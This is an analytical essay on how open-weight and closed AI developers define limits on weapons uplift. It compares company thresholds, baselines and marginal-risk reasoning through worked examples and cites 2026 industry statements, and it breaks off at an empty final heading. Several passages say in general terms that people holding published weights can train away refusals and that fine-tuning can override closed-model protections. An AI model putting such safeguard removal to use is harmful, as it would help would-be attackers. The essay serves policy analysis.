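# Serious weapons uplift as a shared limit for open and closed AI developers

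## Open weights, closed models and the idea of weapons uplift

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access through apps and programming interfaces. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, sell access too, but they also publish models as files that anyone can download. Developers of both kinds have said that a model able to give serious help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons should not be released without limits. They disagree on much else about publishing models, but this shared limit could be a basis for common rules if both understand it in the same way.

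### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these dials until the system can predict text, and their settings hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and the computers to run them has the model itself, while a ChatGPT or Claude subscriber can only connect to a model that someone else runs.

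An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sets out a seven-step scale from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data, their code and no restrictions on use. Open-weight models begin at the fifth step. Many people call them "open source", but most come without the training code or data, and Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licences.

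Not everyone has the hardware to run a large open-weight model. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the weights of Moonshot's newest model at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. That is far more than a single home computer can handle, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines to run it.

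Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer can no longer see what they do with it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Requests to a closed model, by contrast, pass through systems that the developer controls. Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Developers can also correct a flaw in a closed model for every user at once, whereas with open weights they can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it.

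No one can recall the weights after release either, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can therefore open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

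Publishing a model's weights also weakens safeguards against misuse. Some safeguards, such as monitoring, are part of the service around a model and do not cover copies run elsewhere. Others, such as refusals of harmful requests, are trained into the model. People who have the weights can remove those refusals, and Bengio and colleagues judge this to be much easier than with a closed model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable because the model never learns it, though Tse and colleagues do not consider filtering a complete defence.

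The difference between open and closed models is a matter of degree. Users sometimes get past the safeguards of closed models too, although the developer then has a chance to notice and respond. Attackers can also steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

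Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A self-employed decorator filling in a tax return for the first time might need two days and make three mistakes using a search engine and the tax office's guidance notes. With a model that can answer questions about the decorator's own receipts, the job might take an afternoon and contain one mistake. The uplift is the day and a half saved and the two mistakes avoided, not the whole return, most of which the decorator could have managed anyway. It would be much smaller for an accountant, or for the decorator if a free program already did the job equally well.

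Every claim about uplift depends on a baseline, which is whatever the model's help is compared with. For weapons, the baseline might be ordinary web search, the open-weight models already in circulation or the best closed model on sale. A new model may help much more than web search does but no more than the best closed model. The marginal risk of releasing a model is likewise the risk the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as one way to judge open releases, and warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

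A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will act differently, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the weights private. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. These documents typically consist of if-then commitments, and the wording differs between companies.

A limit worded identically for open and closed models might not be equally cautious for both. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower, since monitoring and controlled access can offset some of the risk only while the developer still has them. They also think thresholds could rise over time if outside users help to find and fix dangers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai. The argument has some credibility because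 Z.ai publishes the weights of its own leading models and would have to meet the stricter standard.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

People who favour publishing the weights of capable models worry about who will control the technology. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If a handful of companies own the only strong models, those companies decide who may use them and at what price. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so published weights let smaller firms compete. They also let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims. Open weights also help protect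 privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own machines need not send patients' records to anyone else.

Companies also have business reasons to release weights. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other firms' data centres handle demand while Moonshot continues to sell its own access. Sellers of closed models can have a commercial interest in restricting open weights. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2026 that a ban on open weights would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been the goal. Companies' positions do not always match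 their business models, however. That same month, Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined an industry letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Restriction advocates want conditions on publishing the weights of the most capable models, partly because nobody can take a release back. A closed developer that discovers a danger late can retrain the model, tighten its monitoring or switch the service off. An open-weight developer has no such remedy, so an error in testing before release is permanent. Advocates also worry about misuse, because a published model is available to criminals as well as security researchers, and its developer cannot choose who uses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises the benefits of open weights, including for safety research,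 but says that some models might enable acute forms of misuse if developers released them this way, even with safeguards.

It is harder to say how many people would remove a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and worry mainly about highly motivated ones. Tse and colleagues add that adapting the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, because such groups may also be the most able to carry out an attack, and once one of them has altered a model, it can pass the altered copy to people with far fewer resources. As of February 2026 there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* cautions against treating that as evidence of safety.

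### The American position in 2024

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then released no open-weight model until August 2025. Meta did much to popularize open weights when it released Llama in 2023. Early open-weight models were weaker than their closed rivals. On a composite of four tests compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and by then OpenAI had already released GPT-4o.

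In the same month, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on whether the government should intervene. One chapter, *Policy Approaches*, compares three options. The first is to restrict the publication of weights, for example through licences, export controls or a requirement to release models in stages. This might keep dangerous tools from some people, but it would also slow research, and the risks would persist if other countries did not follow. The second is to accept or actively promote openness, which would burden developers least but leave officials less able to see new risks coming. The third, continuous monitoring, is a middle course. It would cost public money and impose duties on companies, but it would give the government time to build the staff and knowledge to respond.

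According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor risks and to act as models improved. The decision depended largely on marginal risk. In another chapter, *Public Safety*, the agency wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks relative to what people could find on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain, and expected that future models, especially those better at multi-step reasoning, might be different.

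That was the position in mid-2024, but one of its premises soon weakened. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The NTIA's advice against restrictions depended at least partly on the older finding about uplift, but its advice to monitor and be ready to act does not.

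### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months, not years, behind closed ones, so a weapons limit already concerns the developers of both. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

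The gap widens between releases and narrows when a new open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the later figure of 93 is higher only because 29 more days had passed. The gap has not steadily narrowed on this measure either. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind on its release in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 at 95 days in the summer of 2026. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

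Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the measure used. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch in October, three points below the top closed model and slightly above the best from OpenAI and Google. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had come so close before. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 tests, reports that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer lag may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident.

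All these figures compare publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. The figures also measure general ability, so they don't show how far behind a model is in a particular field. The gap in virology, for example, may be larger than in programming, or there may be hardly any gap.

Still, if the pattern holds, abilities that first appear in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one within a year. The closed developer can respond to a dangerous ability with monitoring and restricted accounts, while the open-weight developer that reaches the same ability next has to decide whether to release its model at all. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. Under the framework that Z.ai helped to write, the release of a model that crossed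 the framework's red lines would be suspended. Both sides say they would stop at weapons, but they may have different ideas of how much help is too much, and compared with what.

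## What a weapons limit can mean

A promise not to publish a model that gives serious help with weapons has five parts. The developer has to decide whose abilities count, since a model that helps a beginner a great deal may not help a specialist at all. It has to name the harm, which could be any biological weapon or only one able to kill thousands of people. It has to say how much help is too much and what baseline to compare that help with. It also has to decide whether to respond by keeping the weights private, delaying the release, weakening the model before publishing it or stopping its development. Two developers can use almost the same words but define these parts so differently that one would publish a model the other would hold back.

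Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published limits of this kind, and each has since changed its limit or begun to. Meta announced its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as more rigorous. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth published since September 2023, took effect in July 2026.

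The April 2025 wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but on 18 August the company said it was rewriting it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices.

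On biological and chemical weapons, the three companies' main limits are as follows.

| | Meta, "high" (2026) | Anthropic, known weapons (2026) | OpenAI, "High" (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | Small groups with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| Towards what harm | Spread of known weapons or development of new ones | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats |
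| By how much | "Substantially contribute" | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create the threat |
| Compared with what | No baseline in the limit itself | No baseline in the limit itself | Tools available in 2021 |
| What the developer does | Deploys only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate" | Maintains or improves its existing safeguards | Deploys only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

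### Who is helped, and towards what harm

Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits both start with help to a person who has some scientific training but no special expertise. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI calls such people novices, though they still need a basic background in a relevant field.

Both companies have a second, higher limit that concerns experts and new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment. Anthropic's higher limit covers a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It concerns weapons whose consequences could be comparable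 to those of COVID-19 or worse.

A skilled person who wants to make a known weapon falls between the two levels. A model that made this person much faster could cross Meta's line, although on a plain reading it would cross neither company's. Meta's "high" level applies to any of its threat scenarios, the chains of events that it thinks could end in catastrophe, and one of these involves a well-resourced group of skilled people and a weapon comparable to known ones.

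The kinds of weapon covered have changed too. An earlier version of Anthropic's limit also named radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current one names only chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research because, it said, much of the necessary knowledge is classified, materials and equipment are hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI also counts a threat of any kind only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

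All three companies share a limit on biological and chemical weapons, but only OpenAI and Meta have a comparable one for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The definition doesn't mention novices or experts, so this limit depends on what the model can do, not on whom it helps. Meta's cyber limits also cover large-scale fraud and scams. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. None of them is specifically about cyberattacks, though Anthropic does screen requests for signs of hacking.

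### How much help, and compared with what

"Significantly", "substantially" and "meaningful" are all matters of judgement. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's limit could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. If 10,000 people with basic training tried, the first reading would mean one success and the second would mean 10,000. Even one success might be too many for a weapon that could kill thousands, but an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

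The companies have reasons for leaving out a number. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI does set scores in advance for its automated tests, but it treats reaching one as a sign that a model may have crossed the limit, and it weighs all the other evidence before deciding. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reported an emerging consensus among the Forum's member companies on a core biological threshold. A model that reaches this threshold may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, so a company could accept the threshold and still release every model it made.

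OpenAI defines the baseline most explicitly. It asks what a model adds for a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic gives a baseline date only for its higher limit, where it suggests comparing the model with a world that has no AI better than that of 2023.

Meta applies a baseline earlier, when it chooses which harms its framework should cover. A harm has to be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it on that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools and no general-purpose AI. OpenAI uses nearly the same test and says Meta's framework informed its criteria. Several of Meta's cyber scenarios also compare a model's speed or cost with what would be possible without advanced AI. Meta also looks at similar models from other companies during testing, but its "high" limit does not depend on whether a rival's model is equally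 dangerous.

### What the developer does at the limit

If a model crosses the first limit, all three companies would still deploy it, with safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses in the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

An open-weight developer cannot meet these conditions in the same way, because most of the safeguards are part of the service around a model. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone, so an open-weight developer could make this argument only if the model lacked the dangerous ability or if the safeguards inside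 the weights survived attempts to remove them.

OpenAI, which has published some weights itself, allows for this difference. Under its approach, a decision to publish a model's weights can require a new assessment, even if OpenAI has already tested the model as a closed one. The new tests may include further training, since other people could also train the published model. A model that is within the limit as a closed product could therefore exceed the same limit if its weights were published.

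Meta has softened its response to models at the "critical" risk level, moving the emphasis from stopping development to finding a way to continue. In the February 2025 framework, "high" meant that a model gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and "critical" meant that it would uniquely enable one. Meta would stop developing a critical model if it could not mitigate the risk. The 2026 version keeps the words "uniquely enable" but also counts a model as critical if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while still in development. The response is now "Develop with Mitigations", under which Meta would continue only if safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate". It would still have to stop developing a model that it could not make safe.

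Anthropic has changed its promise more openly. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. But this promise applies to models that can automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger it.

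OpenAI's 2025 text has the strictest written response. If a model reaches "Critical", the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Constantin reports that it also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level and would need stronger safeguards for release. The limit led to a partial pause and extra security, but OpenAI did not abandon the model.

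### One model under five rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the baseline. On a test of a dangerous ability, 10% of people succeed without AI, 40% with the best downloadable model, and 75% with the best closed model. A developer wants to publish the weights of a new model with which 60% succeed. Suppose the rules that limit a gain allow at most 25 percentage points.

| Rule | Result for the new model | Release |
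|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit at 50% success | 60% | Forbidden |
| Limit on the gain over no AI | 60 − 10 = 50 points | Forbidden |
| Limit on the gain over downloadable models | 60 − 40 = 20 points | Allowed |
| Limit on the gain over any model | 60 − 75 = −15 points | Allowed |
| No model that "uniquely enables" success | People can already succeed in other ways | Allowed |

The two rules that forbid the release are the same kind of rule. As long as 10% of people succeed without AI, a limit of 25 percentage points above that figure is an absolute limit of 35%. OpenAI describes its limit in terms of uplift, but the limit works as an absolute threshold because OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, and no later release can change what people had then.

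If the rule compares the new model only with downloadable models, the result depends heavily on how large a gain the developer will accept. With a maximum of 15 points instead of 25, the rule would forbid the release. If the comparison also includes closed models, the rule would allow the release even with a maximum of zero, because the closed model already does better. Moonshot has used a relative limit for its own models, and the choice of rival can decide the result under such a limit.

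"Uniquely enables" is the most permissive rule in the example. Some people succeed without AI, so the new model does not enable anything that was previously impossible. A developer might read the phrase less literally and apply it to a model that made a rare success common, but Meta gives no figure for deciding this. Meta's "high" level could still apply, since a rise from 10% to 60% looks like a substantial contribution. Meta would then require safeguards before deployment, and for a downloadable model those safeguards would have to keep working after people download it.

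Suppose developers publish two more models after this one, with which 80% and then 95% of people succeed. Each model is compared with the previous release, which was the best downloadable model until then, so the three gains are 20, 20 and 15 points. The rule allows all three releases because each gain is below 25 points, but together they raise the success rate from 40% to 95%. If one developer had made the same jump in a single release, the gain would have been 55 points and the rule would have forbidden it, although people would have ended up with the same model.

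The test also stops working near the top of the scale. Once a downloadable model brings the success rate to 75%, no later model can add more than 25 points. The third model would pass however much it helped, and its developer could publish it. A harder test could measure some further gains, but only if developers agreed to replace the old test before success rates rose this high.

### The argument for marginal risk

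Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way of judging open models by their marginal risk in 2024, and the NTIA's advice that year depended on similar reasoning. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A decision about releasing a model should depend on the difference the release would make.
2. People who want to cause harm already have search engines, textbooks and published models, and some of them would succeed with those.
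3. Existing defences would prevent some of the harm in either case, and defenders can use a published model too.
4. Withholding a model has costs, because researchers, companies and the public lose its benefits.
5. A developer or government should therefore restrict a release only if there is evidence that it would add more risk than its benefits justify.

In the example, withholding the new model would prevent at most 20 successes in every hundred attempts, because 40 people could still succeed with the model that is already downloadable. A restriction advocate who cited all 60 would be counting harm that the restriction could not prevent. The same mistake is easy to make with a real model. A correct answer to a dangerous question is weak evidence about the effect of releasing the model until someone has checked whether a search engine or an older model gives the same answer.

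Tse and colleagues consider this approach useful and agree that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already do easily elsewhere. They note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. This gap equally weakens claims that a release would be dangerous and claims that it would add little risk.

A restriction advocate could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. When the evidence is poor, the argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the release. Since nobody can recall published weights, it may be more sensible to make the developer show first that the added risk is low. An openness advocate would reply that the effects of a long delay can also be hard to reverse if users have turned to a few closed suppliers in the meantime. Much of the disagreement over marginal risk is about whether it would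 be worse to release a model wrongly or to delay it wrongly.

### When the baseline moves

The three-release example illustrates the main objection to marginal tests. Each developer takes the current baseline as given, but developers as a group create it. The first step of the argument concerns a single decision, and a rule that works for single decisions can still lead to a bad result over a series of them.

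The problem is worse when developers justify a release by what they expect others to do. If two companies have equally capable unreleased models, each could argue that its release would add nothing because the other is about to publish. If both act on this, both models come out, even though no equivalent model was available before. A comparison with models that are already public at least avoids this circularity.

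Closed developers have also accepted some reasoning about marginal risk. If another company releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It would have to rigorously confirm the release, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one, because a company can stay slightly more protective than its least careful rival while both lower their standards.

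Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other AI systems pose risks anyway. When this argument plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee it, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards and abilities with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others already pose. This would at least let outsiders see the total risk growing, even as the company justified each decision to go ahead.

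A fixed baseline prevents the drift. In the example, 10% succeed without AI, so a limit of 25 points above that baseline would cap every release at 35%, and the developer could publish none of the three. But one downloadable model is already at 40%, so the rule would also forbid new models that are no more dangerous than one people can already download. As downloadable models improve, a fixed rule forbids more releases that would make no difference, and developers will probably find it harder to defend.

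This is openness advocates' strongest reply. Once people can download an equivalent model, withholding another one deprives honest users of its benefits and leaves attackers with what they already had. But the reply depends on the models being equivalent. A model with the same score might run on a much cheaper computer or be easier to adapt, which would give more people the same ability. The reply is also much weaker if the equivalent model has yet to appear. Open models trail closed ones by months, so a developer that waits could give defenders time to prepare, even if someone else eventually publishes a similar model.

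### When the rival is a closed model

A closed model may be a poor baseline even if it scores higher. In the example, 75% of people succeed with the best closed model, but its developer might have switched off the refusals and filters for that test. Suppose that an attacker would succeed only 20% of the time with those safeguards working. The attacker's best option before the release is then the existing downloadable model, at 40%. Publishing the new model would raise that to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points, yet there would seem to be no gain if the new model were compared with the closed model's 75%.

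The safeguards of closed models also fail at times. Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers train a closed model further, which can override its protections. If attackers could get a 55% success rate out of the closed model, the new release would add only five percentage points. The right baseline is what an attacker could actually get from the closed model, which is much harder to measure than its test score.

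An open release adds more risk when closed developers protect their models better, because the same help is harder to get elsewhere. If closed developers let their safeguards lapse, a new open-weight model would look more acceptable by comparison, although the world would be no safer. A closed developer can also tighten its safeguards later, so a comparison on release day may understate the risk the open model adds in the long run.

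### Setting a limit for open weights

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 as a companion to a more general one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. It takes its "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines", which give early warning, from the general framework. It adds a method for deciding how close to those lines an open-weight model should come.

Under this method, developers consider where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what dangerous things it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. They are supposed to judge these together instead of setting a separate test for each. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

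The framework defines who is helped more broadly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's limit on known weapons does. It distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups with computing power comparable to an AI developer's. An open release reaches all of them at once. Testing only what a novice can do with the original model would miss the altered versions that more skilled groups might pass on.

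Tse and colleagues would therefore judge an open-weight model by the most a capable group could get out of it after further training, and a closed model as its developer runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. In the earlier example, this means comparing the open model's 60% with the closed model's 20% with safeguards, rather than its 75% without them. This is another reason for the lower thresholds they favour for open models.

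The framework also bases testing on how a model compares with others, which is in tension with this caution. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. If the best closed model improved from 75% to 95%, a model at 60% could come to need only the lighter measures without having become any less dangerous. The red lines ought to apply to any model that is dangerous in absolute terms, but the developer might discover the danger only by running the more demanding tests. Tse and colleagues recognise that small steps can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold should change.

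This framework gives developers more options than publishing or withholding a model. They can release a green-zone model in full. They could release a yellow-zone model in stages, let approved researchers examine it first, or offer it through a controlled service while deciding whether to release the weights. They suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures outside the model remain, such as better defences.

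Society's ability to withstand harm may be the hardest element to apply. Tse and colleagues say that the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on how well prepared the receiving society is. A closed developer could account for this by offering a model in one country and not in another, but an open-weight developer cannot, because people everywhere can download the same files. It would have to set its limit to suit the least prepared society that the model is likely to reach, or accept that some places will bear more risk than they can handle.

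## What each side has said it would accept

The frameworks of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI bind only the companies that wrote them. A common rule would need wider support, and in the summer of 2026 many AI companies took public positions on open weights. Moonshot had just shown with Kimi K3 that a downloadable Chinese model could come close to the best American ones, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on such models. Most of the statements were about the possible ban, and the speakers often spent only a sentence or two on what they would do about a single dangerous model.

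### Zuckerberg's conditions for publishing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long favoured open weights but has never promised to publish every model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, he said Meta would hold a model back if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and publishing it no longer seemed responsible.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Zuckerberg what kind of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract and that the real question was which behaviours Meta could not mitigate. Patel objected that people who have the weights can train the protections away, and Zuckerberg agreed that some would. He argued that widely shared AI would protect computer systems, because attackers with weaker AI would fail against stronger defences. When Patel asked whether biological weapons might be different, Zuckerberg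 said he was not sure everything worked like software security. He thought the concern made sense and suggested that developers could leave some knowledge out of a model's training.

Zuckerberg had accepted a limit in principle but had not said what harm it covered or how much help would be too much. In an open letter that July, he proposed judging a model's potential for harm against what people could already find with a quick web search (quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). The NTIA made a similar comparison the same month.

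In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta also has commercial reasons to keep models private, so a decision to do so would not by itself show that it had found a danger. When Patel asked in 2024 whether Meta would publish a safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, Zuckerberg said it would, as long as this was helping the company.

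In his newest statement, Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models and argued that safety depends on a balance of power. On cybersecurity, he wrote that the long-term answer "isn't to withhold capabilities" but to distribute them widely. He was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, writing that developers should keep working to reduce the risks in their models and adjust their strategy if "harmful examples emerge". He would rather have governments control dangerous physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments.

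Waiting for harmful examples works poorly for open weights because people would still have the model that helped an attacker, even if Meta responded by withholding its next one. The policy would protect people better if a worrying laboratory result counted as a harmful example, but Zuckerberg does not say whether it would.

The essay is also looser than Meta's framework, under which a model that could substantially contribute to a biological attack needs tested safeguards before deployment. Zuckerberg did not withdraw that rule, so Meta still has a weapons limit. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. But he argues in public that withholding abilities is usually the wrong answer, and in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralisation than about any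 of the specific risks others were raising.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the first version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. They included Meta, Microsoft, the hosting site Hugging Face, and two developers of open-weight models, Mistral and Reflection. Microsoft's later copy (2026) adds OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the research group EleutherAI. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories.

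Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms build on advanced models, keep prices down and give customers control over their own data. They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control of a released model and modified copies are hard to trace. The word "distinct" matters because it means that publishing weights creates some dangers that selling access does not.

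The letter's signatories do not propose a weapons limit. The only attacks they discuss are cyberattacks, and the letter never mentions biology or chemistry. They oppose prohibiting open weights and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Neither position rules out withholding a particular model, and "premature" suggests that some restrictions might be justified later, though the signatories don't say when.

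The signatories also favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is harder to reconcile with a weapons limit because such a limit has to work before anyone is hurt. The more natural reading of the phrase is that harm must happen first. Under that reading, a developer could publish a model that had failed every test of weapons uplift, as long as nobody had yet used a similar model in an attack. An experiment in which a model greatly helped novices might count as a demonstration, although it would demonstrate a risk rather than a harm.

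A company's signature on the letter is weak evidence of its view of weapons. OpenAI signed even though its own framework limits biological and chemical help. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, also signed but said parts of the letter "need further definition over time", Capital Brief reports. A company could oppose a ban on the whole category whether it would withhold a dangerous model or publish it.

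Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched a group of companies that want to use open models for cyber defence. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the company accepts that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but adds that "those risks are not unique to open systems". This is true, since users sometimes get past the protections of closed models too. But the risks may not be equal, and Nvidia's point supports applying a limit to both kinds of model rather than to neither.

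Nvidia wants openness combined with safeguards, rules against malicious use, "rigorous evaluation" and quick repair of problems. It opposes "blanket restrictions" on the most capable open systems, but this again does not rule out a narrower rule. Quick repair is less useful for a published model because its developer cannot recall it.

Hugging Face, Mistral, EleutherAI and Reflection are partners in the alliance and signed the letter. They did not explicitly accept or refuse a weapons limit in either joint statement. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, argued for competition over consolidation. Someone could hold that view and still support withholding a model that helped people make weapons.

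### Amodei's alternative to a ban

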